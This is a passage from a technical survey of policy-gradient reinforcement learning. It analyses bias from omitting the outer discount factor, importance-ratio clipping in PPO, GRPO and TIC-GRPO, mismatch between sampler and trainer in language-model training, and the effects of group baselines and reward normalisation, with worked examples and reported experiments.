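Dropping the outer factor raises the total contribution of the 1,000 small losses from about 1 to 10, while the discounting inside Q still makes the gains too small to outweigh them. The update still points in the wrong direction at γ = 0.999, but at γ = 0.9995 it becomes about 4·p(1−p).

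### Eight algorithms and the limits of the theorem

To see how common the omission is, Nota and Thomas reviewed all the policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library, and the papers that introduced them. All eight algorithms (A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, TD3, TRPO and SAC) leave out explicit outer discounting, and only one of the papers points this out.

The A3C paper wrongly describes the usual update as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected discounted return, and the ACKTR paper wrongly gives a formula without γ^t as that gradient. The SAC paper overstates Thomas's analysis by saying that methods that drop γ^t optimise average reward. Nota and Thomas judge three more papers misleading, though in one case not strictly false.

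The revised paper states explicitly that sharing this omission does not make the eight algorithms equivalent to h. The theorem concerns the expected update summed over an episode, with data from the current policy and exact action values. It does not cover algorithms that add a reward for randomness, replay old data or use natural gradients, which rescale the update by a matrix. PPO and TRPO build a temporary objective from each batch, and that objective does have a gradient. The theorem also shows only that h *need not* be a gradient. In an episode with a single decision, for instance, the outer factor is 1, so leaving it out does not change the update.

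### Separate parameters and discount factors near 1

Both backward examples force the policy to act alike in different states. If each state has its own parameters, omitting γ^t changes how fast the policy improves in each state, but not the direction. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, prove that with exact action values the policy then converges to an optimal one under any weighting for which each state's weights, multiplied by the step sizes, sum to infinity. Without that condition, the policy can fail to converge to an optimal one even with the correct discounting.

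Wang and colleagues verify the condition for the update h, rescaled so that the state weights sum to 1, when every state can be a starting state. For softmax policies with a unique best action in each state, they also compare its speed with that of the exact gradient rescaled in the same way. Both gaps to the optimal return eventually shrink in proportion to 1/t, and their ratio is the average over states of

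(discounted share of visits) / (undiscounted share of visits)

under the optimal policy. Suppose there are two states, with shares of 80% and 20% under discounting and 60% and 40% without. The ratio is 0.92, so the biased update ends up with a gap 8% smaller. If the two pairs of shares are swapped, the ratio is 1.375 and the biased update is slower.

For policies that share parameters, Wang and colleagues show that the rescaled update has an additive bias at most proportional to 1−γ, which leaves a floor of order (1−γ)² in the squared gradient. For tasks that end, the constant grows with the square of the assumed bound on expected episode length, so it can be very large. At γ = 0.99 and a bound of 1,000 steps, the limit on the bias is 200 times the largest gradient that the same assumptions allow, which makes it uninformative. With a bound of 10 steps, the limit is a fifth of that gradient.

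Nota measures the bias against the undiscounted return instead and again finds that it is at most proportional to 1−γ, for episodes of limited length. Raising γ toward 1 during training can therefore make the bias fade. If 1−γ shrinks at least in proportion to the step size, the bias meets the condition of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, and the undiscounted gradient goes to zero. With steps of 1/t, γ could rise as 1 − 1/t, reaching 0.99 at step 100 and 0.999 at step 1,000. The theorem guarantees only a stationary point, although Nota describes the result as convergence to a locally optimal policy.

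### The average-reward reading

In tasks that never end, there is a better case for the omission. Thomas starts from the fact that the long-run average reward can be written using discounted values, whatever the value of γ:

average reward = (1−γ) Σ_s μ(s)V(s),

where μ(s) is the long-run share of time the policy spends in state s. Differentiating the right side gives two terms, as before. The algorithms without γ^t follow the first, Σ_s μ(s)∇V(s), and ignore the second. They therefore follow the average-reward gradient (in Thomas's case, the natural gradient) whenever

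Σ_s V(s)∇μ(s) = 0.

This holds if the policy has no influence on which states occur, as when a website shows advertisements to visitors who arrive independently of one another. But then an action affects only its own reward, so there is little reason to discount. In most tasks where planning matters, actions change the states that follow, and the second term need not be small.

Thomas's test roughly satisfies the condition. The state moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 whatever the policy does, and the reward is the negative squared distance between the action and the state. The policy has to use the same average action in every state. Without discounting, the best average action is about 0.5. At γ = 0.5 it is about 0.01, because nearly all the weight is on the first few steps. The algorithms corrected to include γ^t found the discounted optimum, while those without it stayed near 0.5 for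 every γ.

Episodic tasks need a different long-run distribution, because otherwise the process spends almost all its time in the final state. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines one by joining successive episodes into a single continuing process. Thomas's interpretation then also applies to episodic tasks, but it still requires a condition of the same kind.

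### What happens in experiments

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) compared standard PPO, which omits γ^t, with a version that restores it, using 12 combinations of simulated robot and discount factor. Standard PPO did better in 8 of them, even when they measured performance by the discounted return, which restoring γ^t is supposed to improve.

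Their explanation is that late steps help the network learn useful internal features. To test this, they gave the network a second output, which never controls the robot, and trained it on the part of the update that γ^t removes. Late steps could then influence the robot's behaviour only through the shared layers. This network outperformed the corrected version in all 8 cases and roughly matched standard PPO in 5, so better features seem to explain much, but not all, of standard PPO's advantage.

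They then reversed the sign of the reward once γ^t had fallen below 0.05, which at γ = 0.99 happens after about 300 steps. Rewards that late hardly affect the discounted return, yet standard PPO did much worse than the corrected version in 10 of 12 cases. This resembles the shared-policy example, in which late steps pull the parameters away from values that suit the early steps. Laroche and Tachet des Combes concede that such examples apply to their theory too, but conjecture that neural networks have enough capacity to avoid the problem. The reversed-reward results are evidence against relying on this conjecture, because the network received the time step as an input and could in principle have learned separate behaviour for early and late steps.

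Many researchers aim to maximise the undiscounted return and use γ only to trade bias against variance. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) follows this convention. If that is the goal, leaving out γ^t is correct, and the bias comes from the discounting inside Q. Zhang and colleagues found that this bias also helped: when they measured undiscounted return, PPO always did best with a critic discount factor below 1. Lower variance is one reason. A critic with γ = 1 also seemed to generalise worse. Averaging its training targets over extra sampled transitions should have reduced noise, but it significantly lowered performance in 4 of 6 tasks.

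These experiments cover a few simulated robots and one algorithm. Nota and Thomas still list as an open question the practical success of methods that omit the outer discount factor, especially in episodic tasks.

### Episodes without discounting

When γ = 1, the outer factor is 1 at every step, so omitting it changes nothing and h is the exact gradient of the undiscounted return. Training language models usually uses γ = 1, since a response ends after a limited number of tokens and often receives a single reward at the end.

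Most convergence theory assumes γ below 1, and the smoothness constant derived earlier, r_max(G²+K)/(1−γ)², becomes infinite at γ = 1. If a single reward arrives after at most H steps, the same derivation gives L = r_max·H·(G²+K), which is finite because response length is limited to H.

Without a limit on episode length, the return can even be discontinuous in the policy. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) gives an example in which a policy can stay in a state forever for a return of 0 or leave for a return of −1. A policy with any positive probability of leaving eventually leaves, so its return is −1. A softmax policy never gives an action zero probability, so its return is −1 at every θ, and ascent cannot get close to the optimal value of 0. Lee and Ryu prove that the undiscounted return is continuous among policies that give every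 action positive probability, provided that returns are finite, and they prove the policy gradient formula for such policies. When no reward is negative, these policies can come arbitrarily close to the optimal return.

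## Data from an older policy and clipped importance ratios

Most of the estimators so far use samples from the current policy. Sampling often takes more computing time than the update, especially when a language model writes thousands of tokens (word pieces) per response, so engineers usually make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the data come from an older policy than the one being updated. Even for the first update, the data can come from a slightly different policy, because a separate program often generates the responses, and its token probabilities differ a little from the trainer's.

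### How old data bias the gradient

On the two-action bandit, suppose the samples come from an older policy that picks the first action with probability q, while the current policy picks it with probability p. The score then has mean q(1−p) − (1−q)p = q − p instead of zero. If both actions earn −1, the true gradient is zero everywhere, but the expected estimate is p − q. Any small difference between the two policies therefore grows with each update until new samples arrive. If both actions earn +1, the expected estimate is q − p, which moves the current policy back towards the older one.

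Subtracting the average reward would fix this example, but it does not fix long responses. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) points out that GRPO's advantage, the reward minus the group's average, has a mean of zero for each prompt but not for each prefix (the text written so far). Prefixes on the way to a correct answer have a positive expected advantage, and prefixes that already contain an error have a negative one. The update therefore moves the policy towards the sampling policy on good prefixes and away from it on bad ones, regardless of which next token is better. The paper calls this part of the update the drift.

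### The exact correction

Importance sampling removes the bias by weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. For a whole trajectory, the environment's probabilities cancel, which leaves

∇J(θ) = E_old[ ρ(τ) R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) ], where ρ(τ) = Π_t π_θ(a_t|s_t)/π_old(a_t|s_t).

Importance weighting is exact whenever the old policy can produce every action that the current one can. But a response's weight is the product of its per-token probability ratios, so small changes in the policy can make it very large or very small. For a 1,000-token response, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 if the current policy makes every token 1% more likely, and about 1/23,000 if it makes every token 1% less likely.

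Small random differences mostly cancel. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and each token's ratio is independently 1.01 or 0.99 with equal probability under the old policy. The product of these ratios, ρ, has mean 1 and mean square 1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.1, so the correction works well. If the ratios are instead 1.1 or 0.9, the mean square of ρ is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000. The effective sample size is the number of samples divided by the mean square of their weights, so 21,000 old responses are about as useful as one new response.

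### One ratio per token

The usual compromise multiplies each token's score by only that token's importance ratio. This corrects for sampling that token from the old policy, but the tokens before and after it still come from the old policy.

The error in the later tokens can reverse the gradient. Suppose the policy can stop for a guaranteed reward of 0.5, or continue to a second choice that earns 1 if it is correct. The old policy chose correctly 40% of the time, and the current one does 60% of the time. Continuing is now worth 0.1 more than stopping, but in the old data it is worth 0.1 less. The token-level estimate therefore lowers the probability of continuing when it should raise it. Weighting by the full product of the ratios would correct this.

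The earlier tokens also matter. If a task gives a reward of 1 only when all 1,000 tokens are correct, the true gradient for one token is proportional to the probability that the current policy gets the other 999 right. The token-level estimate uses the old policy's probability instead. If the current policy is 1% more likely than the old one to get each token right, the estimate is too small by a factor of about 21,000. The compounding of these small differences causes variance in the exact correction and bias in the token-level estimate.

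PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) builds on this compromise. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, show that its bias is proportional to the distance that θ has moved since sampling:

‖∇J(θ) − g_PPO(θ, θ_old)‖ ≤ R‖θ − θ_old‖.

The constant R depends on the rewards, the scores, the horizon and the clipping range. The proof bounds how much the distribution of visited states can change when θ changes. In the examples above, R must be large because the horizon is long or a small change alters which action is better.

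### Capping and clipping the ratios

A single ratio can still be large, so most algorithms limit it. On the bandit with q = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the ratio is 5 for the better action and 0.56 for the other. With the exact ratio, the estimate has mean 0.25 and variance 0.56. Truncating the ratio at 2 lowers the variance to 0.09 but also lowers the mean to 0.10. Truncation also brings back some of the drift, since the expected estimate is −0.15 instead of zero when both actions earn 1.

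PPO's clip works differently. Its objective for one sample with advantage A and ratio r is

min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ), usually with ε = 0.2.

A sample contributes no gradient if its advantage is positive and r is above 1+ε, or if its advantage is negative and r is below 1−ε. In the bandit example with the average reward as baseline, this applies to both actions, so the gradient estimate is exactly zero and learning stops until new data arrive. However, clipping does not limit r when the advantage is negative and r is large.

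Two methods for language models use one ratio for the whole response. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) takes the geometric mean of the token ratios and clips it. TIC-GRPO (Pang, Luo and Jin, 2025) takes the full product of the token ratios and caps it from above. The table uses ε = 0.2 and a cap of 1.2 for TIC-GRPO.

| Method | Weight if all 1,000 ratios are 1.01 | Largest weight | Remaining bias |
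|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | All of it, including drift |
| Full product | 21,000 | No limit | None |
| Token ratio | 1.01 | No limit | Other tokens follow the old policy |
| Token ratio truncated at 2 | 1.01 | 2 | Same, plus some drift |
| PPO clip | 1.01 | 1.2, or no limit for negative advantages | Same, plus the samples it drops |
| GSPO | 1.01 | 1.2, or no limit for negative advantages | The weight is not the true ratio of probabilities |
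| TIC-GRPO | 1.2 | 1.2 | Responses above the cap count too little |

The cap in TIC-GRPO greatly reduces the variance. If ρ⁺ is the capped ratio and c is the cap, then (ρ⁺)² ≤ cρ, and since ρ has mean 1, the mean square of the weight is at most c. In the example with token ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, the mean square falls from 21,000 to at most 1.2. But the average weight also falls, from 1 to about 0.12, because most of the exact correction came from a few responses with very large ratios. The method is therefore accurate only while the two policies assign similar probabilities to whole responses.

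### Convergence of PPO with clipping

Jin, Li and Wang (2024), in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, analyse a fixed number of updates per batch. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and action probabilities whose gradients are Lipschitz in θ. Let φ measure the bias from sampling and from estimating advantages. If the total step size per batch goes to zero but the step sizes have an infinite sum, the lower limit of the squared gradient norm is almost surely at most a constant times the upper limit of φ. If φ is eventually zero and the step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro conditions, the gradient converges to zero, both almost surely and in mean square. They set φ to zero for Monte Carlo sampling, which is consistent only if φ measures the average error, but their formula for φ describes the error of a single sample.

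The proof shows why clipping adds little bias when steps are small. If the gradient of an action's probability π is Lipschitz, its length is at most √(2Lπ), where L here is the Lipschitz constant of that gradient. With steps of size η, only actions whose probability under the old policy is of order η² or less can have ratios outside the clipping range. These actions contribute at most order η to the gradient, so the clipping bias shrinks with the step size.

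The condition on the probabilities allows unbounded scores, which Jin and colleagues present as an advantage for neural networks. Their example is a policy that depends on the product of two weights, like the earlier one with probability σ(vw). The second derivative of this probability is unbounded, so the example violates both their condition and the stricter one that theirs is meant to relax.

Döring and colleagues explain when reusing data helps. They assume bounded, Lipschitz scores and a fixed horizon. With exact gradients, C batches and K updates per batch, they prove

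min ‖∇J‖² ≤ 2F/(ηCK) + η²(K−1)(2K−1)R²G²/6,

where F is the initial return gap and G bounds the length of an update. The second term follows from the ascent inequality, because after k updates the bias is at most R·ηkG, and averaging k² over one batch gives (K−1)(2K−1)/6.

If F = R = G = L = 1, where L is the smoothness constant of J, and there are 1,000 batches with η = 0.001, then the bound is 2 with one update per batch, 0.023 with 100, and 0.33 with 1,000. The bound is lowest, at 0.021, with about 144 updates per batch. But a single update per batch with a step size close to 1 gives 0.002. Reusing batches helps here because the step size is too small. This is common in practice because nobody knows L.

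They also prove a bound for sampled gradients with several shuffled passes over each batch, which they say earlier proofs did not cover. The bound includes a floor of 12σ²/N, where N is the number of state-action pairs in a batch. This floor is probably a weakness of the proof, because when the total step per batch is small, all the updates from one batch act like a single ordinary step, and noise from different batches averages out. The bound also has a term proportional to ηKm/ε, where K now counts passes over the data, m is the number of minibatches per pass and ε is the clipping range. A narrower range weakens the guarantee because more samples fall outside it. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2024) studies a modified algorithm that converges to an optimal policy, with the clipping range affecting only the constant in the convergence rate.

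### GRPO and TIC-GRPO

Pang and colleagues compare three updates for language models. All three use the reward minus the group's average as the advantage A, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Write g_t for the score of token t, T for the maximum response length and c for the cap. One response contributes

- GRPO: A/(its own length) · Σ_t r_t g_t, with PPO's clipping
- GRPO₂: (A/T) · Σ_t min(r_t, c) g_t
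- TIC-GRPO: (A/T) · min(Π_t r_t, c) · Σ_t g_t.

GRPO₂ exists only for comparison. It shares the cap and the denominator of TIC-GRPO but keeps one ratio per token.

The theory makes three main assumptions.

1. Every token's score is Lipschitz in θ, with one constant ℓ for all tokens and prefixes.
2. Rewards are at most R in absolute value, and every policy gives every possible token a positive probability.
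3. Each inner update uses new prompts and new responses, drawn from the old policy independently of all earlier updates since the last refresh.

The scores need not be bounded. Since −log π is nonnegative and has an ℓ-Lipschitz gradient, the squared score is at most 2ℓ(−log π). Its average over the next token is therefore at most 2ℓ times the policy's next-token entropy, which is at most log V for a vocabulary of size V.

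The difference between token and response ratios comes from the cross terms between scores. Under the current policy, the cross terms average to zero, as in Yuan and colleagues' noise bound, so E‖Σ g_t‖² is a sum of T terms. In TIC-GRPO, the inequality (ρ⁺)² ≤ cρ bounds an average over old responses by one over current responses, where the cross terms again average to zero. In GRPO₂, capping gives the weighted scores a nonzero mean, so they can all point the same way, and the squared length of their sum can be of order T². After division by T², the variance of one response's contribution is at most of order 1/T for TIC-GRPO and of order 1 for GRPO₂. Pang and colleagues construct two-token examples that attain both orders.

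With N rounds of sampling, B prompts per update and G responses per prompt, their bounds on the average squared gradient are of order

TIC-GRPO: T/N + T·√((1/B + 1/G)/N)

GRPO₂: T/N + T^{3/2}·√((1/B + 1/G)/N).

At T = 1,000, the extra factor √T is about 32. This gap does not prove that TIC-GRPO learns faster, because both results are upper bounds. With one update per round, for example, every ratio is 1 and the two methods take identical steps, but the bounds still differ by √T.

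The constants are also very large. Under the same assumptions, the squared gradient cannot exceed R²ℓT, so a bound above this value gives no information. With the paper's explicit constants, B = 32, G = 8, c = 1.2 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the TIC-GRPO bound falls below R²ℓT only after about 470,000 rounds. The GRPO₂ bound needs about 460 million rounds at T = 1,000. In the paper's experiments, one pass over roughly 17,000 problems in batches of 128 takes about 140 rounds.

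The original GRPO has two further problems. First, its clip does not limit large ratios when the advantage is negative, so the bound contains the square of the largest inverse probability among the sampled tokens. A token that the old policy chose with probability 0.0001 contributes a factor of 100 million. Second, dividing by each response's length gives short responses more weight per token, which adds a bias that larger batches do not remove. The bound on this bias is proportional to the variance of response lengths divided by their mean. For a mean of 1,000 tokens, it is below the trivial bound R²ℓT only if the standard deviation of the lengths is under 9 tokens.

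### Are the samples really fresh?

Under the third assumption, the noise in each update has mean zero given the current θ. This no longer holds when a batch is reused, because the earlier updates have moved θ in the direction of that batch's noise. If one batch supplies four small updates, its noise n moves θ by 4ηn in total. Noise from four independent batches partly cancels and typically adds up to half as much, so reuse quadruples the variance of the movement. Su and colleagues include a separate term for this effect in their PPO bound, alongside the errors from the critic, clipping and the change of policy.

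Some common training setups nearly satisfy the assumption. If the program splits a batch of 128 into four minibatches of 32 and uses each once, every update uses responses that have not yet influenced θ. The prompts are not quite independent, because the program draws them without replacement. Pang and colleagues use these batch sizes, but they state that their experiments reuse each trajectory for four updates. If so, the assumption fails in their experiments, as it does in any PPO implementation that makes several passes over its data. They also divide by the average number of sampled tokens instead of T. They acknowledge both differences.

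They trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and compared TIC-GRPO with GSPO and a version of GRPO with asymmetric clipping. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 32 responses per problem for the two AIME competitions.

| Benchmark | GRPO, 1.7B | GSPO, 1.7B | TIC-GRPO, 1.7B | GRPO, 8B | GSPO, 8B | TIC-GRPO, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.17 | 10.31 | 11.77 | 31.35 | 30.21 | 33.34 |
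| AIME 2025 | 5.31 | 6.24 | 6.98 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 24.12 |
| MATH500 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.67 | 11.23 | 12.11 | 19.88 | 20.00 | 21.00 |

TIC-GRPO scores highest in all eight comparisons, but the margins are small. With the larger model, its lead over GRPO on MATH500 is seven problems out of 500, and the results include no measure of variation between training runs. With the smaller model on AIME 2024, the cap alone raised GRPO's score from 9.17 to 10.31 and the full-response ratio alone raised it to 10.62, so both changes seem to help.

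The method's updates were also smaller and steadier than GSPO's. Over the first 200 steps, the mean squared change in the parameters was 21% lower for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 26% lower for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, and its standard deviation was 69% and 76% lower, respectively. This agrees with the theory's prediction of lower variance, though a capped weight that is often below 1 would also make the updates smaller.

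### Replaying much older data

Experience replay stores samples from many past policies and mixes them into each update. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization*, select old samples according to how much they reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. In the basic tradeoff they describe, reusing samples lowers the variance but adds more bias as the samples get older.

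Their assumptions lead to a simple bound on this bias. Suppose that one sample's contribution to the gradient has length at most M, and that changing θ by a distance d changes the action probabilities by at most Ud in total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes). The discounted distribution of states then changes by at most γ/(1−γ) times as much. If the algorithm corrects the action with a ratio and knows the current advantages, a replayed sample has a bias of at most

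2M · U · γ/(1−γ) · ‖θ − θ_old‖.

If each update moves θ by at most ηM, the bias grows at most linearly with the sample's age. At γ = 0.99 the factor γ/(1−γ) is 99, so in the worst case even slightly old data could badly bias the gradient estimate. Using old advantages would add more error.

Averaging the last k batches divides the variance of each gradient estimate by about k, but this helps less than the factor of k suggests, because each batch enters k successive updates. Its noise n still moves θ by k · ηn/k = ηn in total, the same as without replay. The ascent inequality does not cover this case, because it assumes noise with mean zero given θ. Zheng and colleagues therefore model the dependence between updates explicitly. In their experiments, selective replay consistently sped up learning.

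### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Language model training usually runs one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients. According to Li and colleagues, a 2025 report by Yao and colleagues showed that two widely used programs, vLLM and FSDP, assign different token probabilities even with identical weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this mismatch is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. A tiny numerical difference can change which parts they use.

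Some systems also let the sampler keep old weights while the trainer moves on. Li and colleagues separate the two causes by having the trainer recompute each token's probability with the sampler's weights. If p is the trainer's current probability, p_old its probability with the sampler's weights, and q the sampler's own probability, then

log p − log q = (log p − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q).

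The first bracket is the policy lag and the second is the numerical discrepancy. When the sampler used 8-bit numbers to save memory, the numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout training. Over a long response this added up to 8.9, a factor of about 7,300 in probability. A constant discrepancy acts like a fixed additive bias. The lag started near zero and grew a hundredfold. Lag produces a feedback loop, because bias moves θ further from the sampler's weights, which increases the bias.

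They trained models on Countdown, a number puzzle, for 40 steps. The stale sampler kept its initial weights throughout. They tested truncated ratios and also score centring, which subtracts the sampler's average score at each prefix and so removes the drift. Their own method, DLC, combines centring with PPO's clip on the lag ratio, and copies the current weights to the sampler when the effective sample size falls below half the batch. The table shows test accuracy in percent for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which started at 8.2 and reached 46.5 with matching samples.

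| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| PPO clip | 26.2 | 0.0 | not run |
| Truncated token ratio | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Truncated ratio with centring | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |
| DLC | not run | 31.7 | 30.3 |

Centring is enough to correct the numerical discrepancy, but when the data come from an older policy, it leaves a bias that grew in proportion to the distance θ had moved, as Döring and colleagues' bound allows. The importance ratio corrects part of this bias, but training with the best correction still scored more than 14 points below training with fresh samples. DLC stayed slightly closer to the fresh-sample policy than truncated ratios with centring did, but was no more accurate.

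PPO's clip failed because it measured each ratio against the trainer's policy just before the batch, so it limited how far the policy moved within that batch but not how far it had already moved from the sampler. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, truncated ratios stopped working at step 11, when their effective sample size fell below half. By step 30, the policy was 152 times as far from the fresh-sample policy as two independent fresh-sample runs were from each other. These results come from small models with an unusually stale sampler, so the numbers may not carry over to large systems.

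A handful of tokens can also cause a collapse. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports sequences in which the sampler gave one token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave it about 0.01, while the other tokens differed by only about 0.001. Batches with more such sequences also had larger gradients and a greater mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. Some sequence-level corrections failed. This can happen with a geometric mean, because one token ratio of 0.025 among 1,000 ratios of 1 gives a mean of 0.996, so the bad token keeps almost its full weight. Strict filtering kept such data out of training.

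Other fixes try to prevent the mismatch. Li and colleagues list kernels (low-level numerical routines) whose results do not depend on batch size, 16-bit floating-point training, a more precise final layer, and reusing the sampler's choice of experts in the trainer. The sampler should also report the probabilities it used to draw each token and pass on the exact tokens, because converting text back into tokens can give a different sequence. To reduce the effects of lag, systems can limit the age of the weights, or lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls.

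Matching the two programs will not prevent every collapse. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) saw accuracy drop suddenly late in training with five algorithms, including GRPO and GSPO, on two model families. They attribute the drop to the policy concentrating on a single way of solving problems. Prompting the model with several solution methods, and balancing how fast it learned them, kept training stable and raised scores by up to 13.4 percentage points.

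## Group baselines, normalisation and wrong rewards

Even with fresh samples and matching programs, GRPO's expected update can differ from the gradient because of how it turns rewards into advantages. It subtracts the group's average reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and divides each response's contribution by its length. Scaling by a factor that varies across prompts or responses makes ascent follow a different objective or none, whereas a constant factor only changes the step size.

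### Which baselines are unbiased

When an algorithm samples several responses to a prompt, the baseline for one response may depend on the others. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the condition: given the prompt, the baseline must be independent of the response it applies to. The average reward b_i of the other G−1 responses, known as the leave-one-out baseline, meets this condition. GRPO's group mean r̄ does not, because it includes the response's own reward r_i. But r̄ = [r_i + (G−1)b_i]/G, and therefore

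r_i − r̄ = ((G−1)/G) · (r_i − b_i).

Using the group mean as a baseline only multiplies the expected gradient by (G−1)/G, where G is the group size. For groups of 8 this factor is 7/8, which gives a relative bias with m = 1/64 and no additive part. A learning rate 8/7 times as large cancels this bias.

Other baselines that use the response itself can seriously harm learning. If a baseline predicted each response's reward perfectly, subtracting it would always leave zero, and learning would stop. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* predicts rewards from the model's internal activations and avoids this problem by sampling two responses per prompt and using the activations from one to compute the baseline for the other.

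With truncated importance ratios, adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group mean removes this dependence when the whole response has a single ratio. When each token has its own truncated ratio, subtracting the group mean generally still leaves a bias, and score centring is also needed.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

For a pass-or-fail reward and success probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). In a large group the sample value is close to this, so a prompt's expected update becomes

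∇p / √(p(1−p)) = ∇[2·arcsin(√p)].

Davis and Recht (2025) conclude in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO ascends the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts, while plain policy gradient ascends the average of p. The two objectives are equivalent for a single prompt, since both increase with p, but they can conflict when there are several prompts.

Suppose a policy has one parameter and is trained on two prompts. The first prompt has p = 0.5 and ∇p = +1, and the second has p = 0.01 and ∇p = −0.3. The gradient of the average success rate is (1 − 0.3)/2 = +0.35. Dividing each prompt's gradient by the standard deviation of its reward multiplies the first term by 2 and the second by about 10, so the average becomes (2 − 3.02)/2 ≈ −0.51. Ascent then lowers the average success rate, however small its steps are.

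Davis and Recht derive the objectives behind other reweightings in the same way. The last column of the table shows each of them applied to this example.

| Update, for large groups | Objective per prompt | Weight on ∇p | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | p | 1 | +0.35 |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 2·arcsin(√p) | 1/√(p(1−p)) | −0.51 |
| Divide by the variance | log(p/(1−p)) | 1/(p(1−p)) | −13 |
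| Average the scores of correct responses only | log p | 1/p | −14 |

Practical groups are small, which weakens the effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when k of G responses are correct, the GRPO update for that prompt is exactly

(√(k(G−k))/G) · (mean score of correct responses − mean score of incorrect ones).

Averaging over k gives the weight on ∇p for any group size. With 8 responses per prompt, the weight is 1.86 at p = 0.5 and only 2.6 at p = 0.01, because most groups for the hard prompt contain no success and contribute nothing. The average update in the example is then +0.54, and it becomes negative only above about 60 responses per prompt.

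Bay and Yearick also estimated the effect of normalisation on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with success rates measured for an 8-billion-parameter model. They calculated the share of the total update that goes to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. With large groups, normalisation would raise this share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of 8, it rose from 14.3% to 17.0%.

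For every group size, the normalised update is the gradient of an objective, unlike the update without the outer discount factor. When that objective is smooth, the convergence theorems apply, but its stationary points may not be stationary points of the average success rate.

### Arguments for and against normalisation

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* defends the division as a way of adapting the step size. In its model, each prompt has one correct answer, and the curvature of the success rate p is at most proportional to p(1−p). This limit is lower for prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves, so ascent can take longer steps there. With exact gradients, normalisation multiplies the bound on each prompt's squared gradient by 2.5 times the average standard deviation along the run, which improves the bound if that average is below 0.4. If every prompt stayed at p = 0.5, the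 factor would be 1.25, worsening the bound.

This proof assumes that the prompts have orthogonal features, so training on one prompt leaves the others unchanged and the two-prompt conflict cannot occur. In the paper's measurements, gradients for different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but became more coupled later.

The paper's variant, IS-GRPO, does not need the assumption. It picks each prompt with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, then applies the normalised update. On average, this sampling cancels the division by the standard deviation, so the expected update points along the true gradient. In the example, IS-GRPO picks the first prompt 83% of the time, and the expected update is positive again. The practical version estimates the standard deviations from past samples, so the cancellation is only approximate.

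In the paper's experiments, normalisation helped when prompts differed in difficulty. After 300 iterations on school mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with normalisation led the unnormalised version by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, though the gap later narrowed. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on problems it could mostly solve already, the difference was within the variation between runs, and IS-GRPO kept a small lead.

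Bay and Yearick's simulation gives similar support. They trained 6,000 prompts, each with its own parameter, for 150 steps. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with normalisation and 0.88 without. But the prompts shared no parameters, so their updates could not conflict. Normalisation also divides each update by a standard deviation of at most 1/2, which at least doubles it, so some of the gain may come from larger steps.

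Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards affects noise differently depending on its source. With pass-or-fail rewards, the sampling noise from a prompt has a variance roughly proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability of passing, so the division evens it out across prompts. But the division amplifies noise of a fixed size, such as random error in a graded score. At a reward variance of 0.0099, it multiplies the variance of that noise by 101. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the variance of the normalised estimate that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

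Normalisation can also change the final policy when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, as with a diversity bonus. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), normalisation shifted the predicted balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models settled within 0.01 of the predictions.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate, but they don't consider the choice very important. A policy flexible enough to solve every prompt maximises all of them. They compare the choice to that between logistic and hinge loss in classification, where the better loss varies by task.

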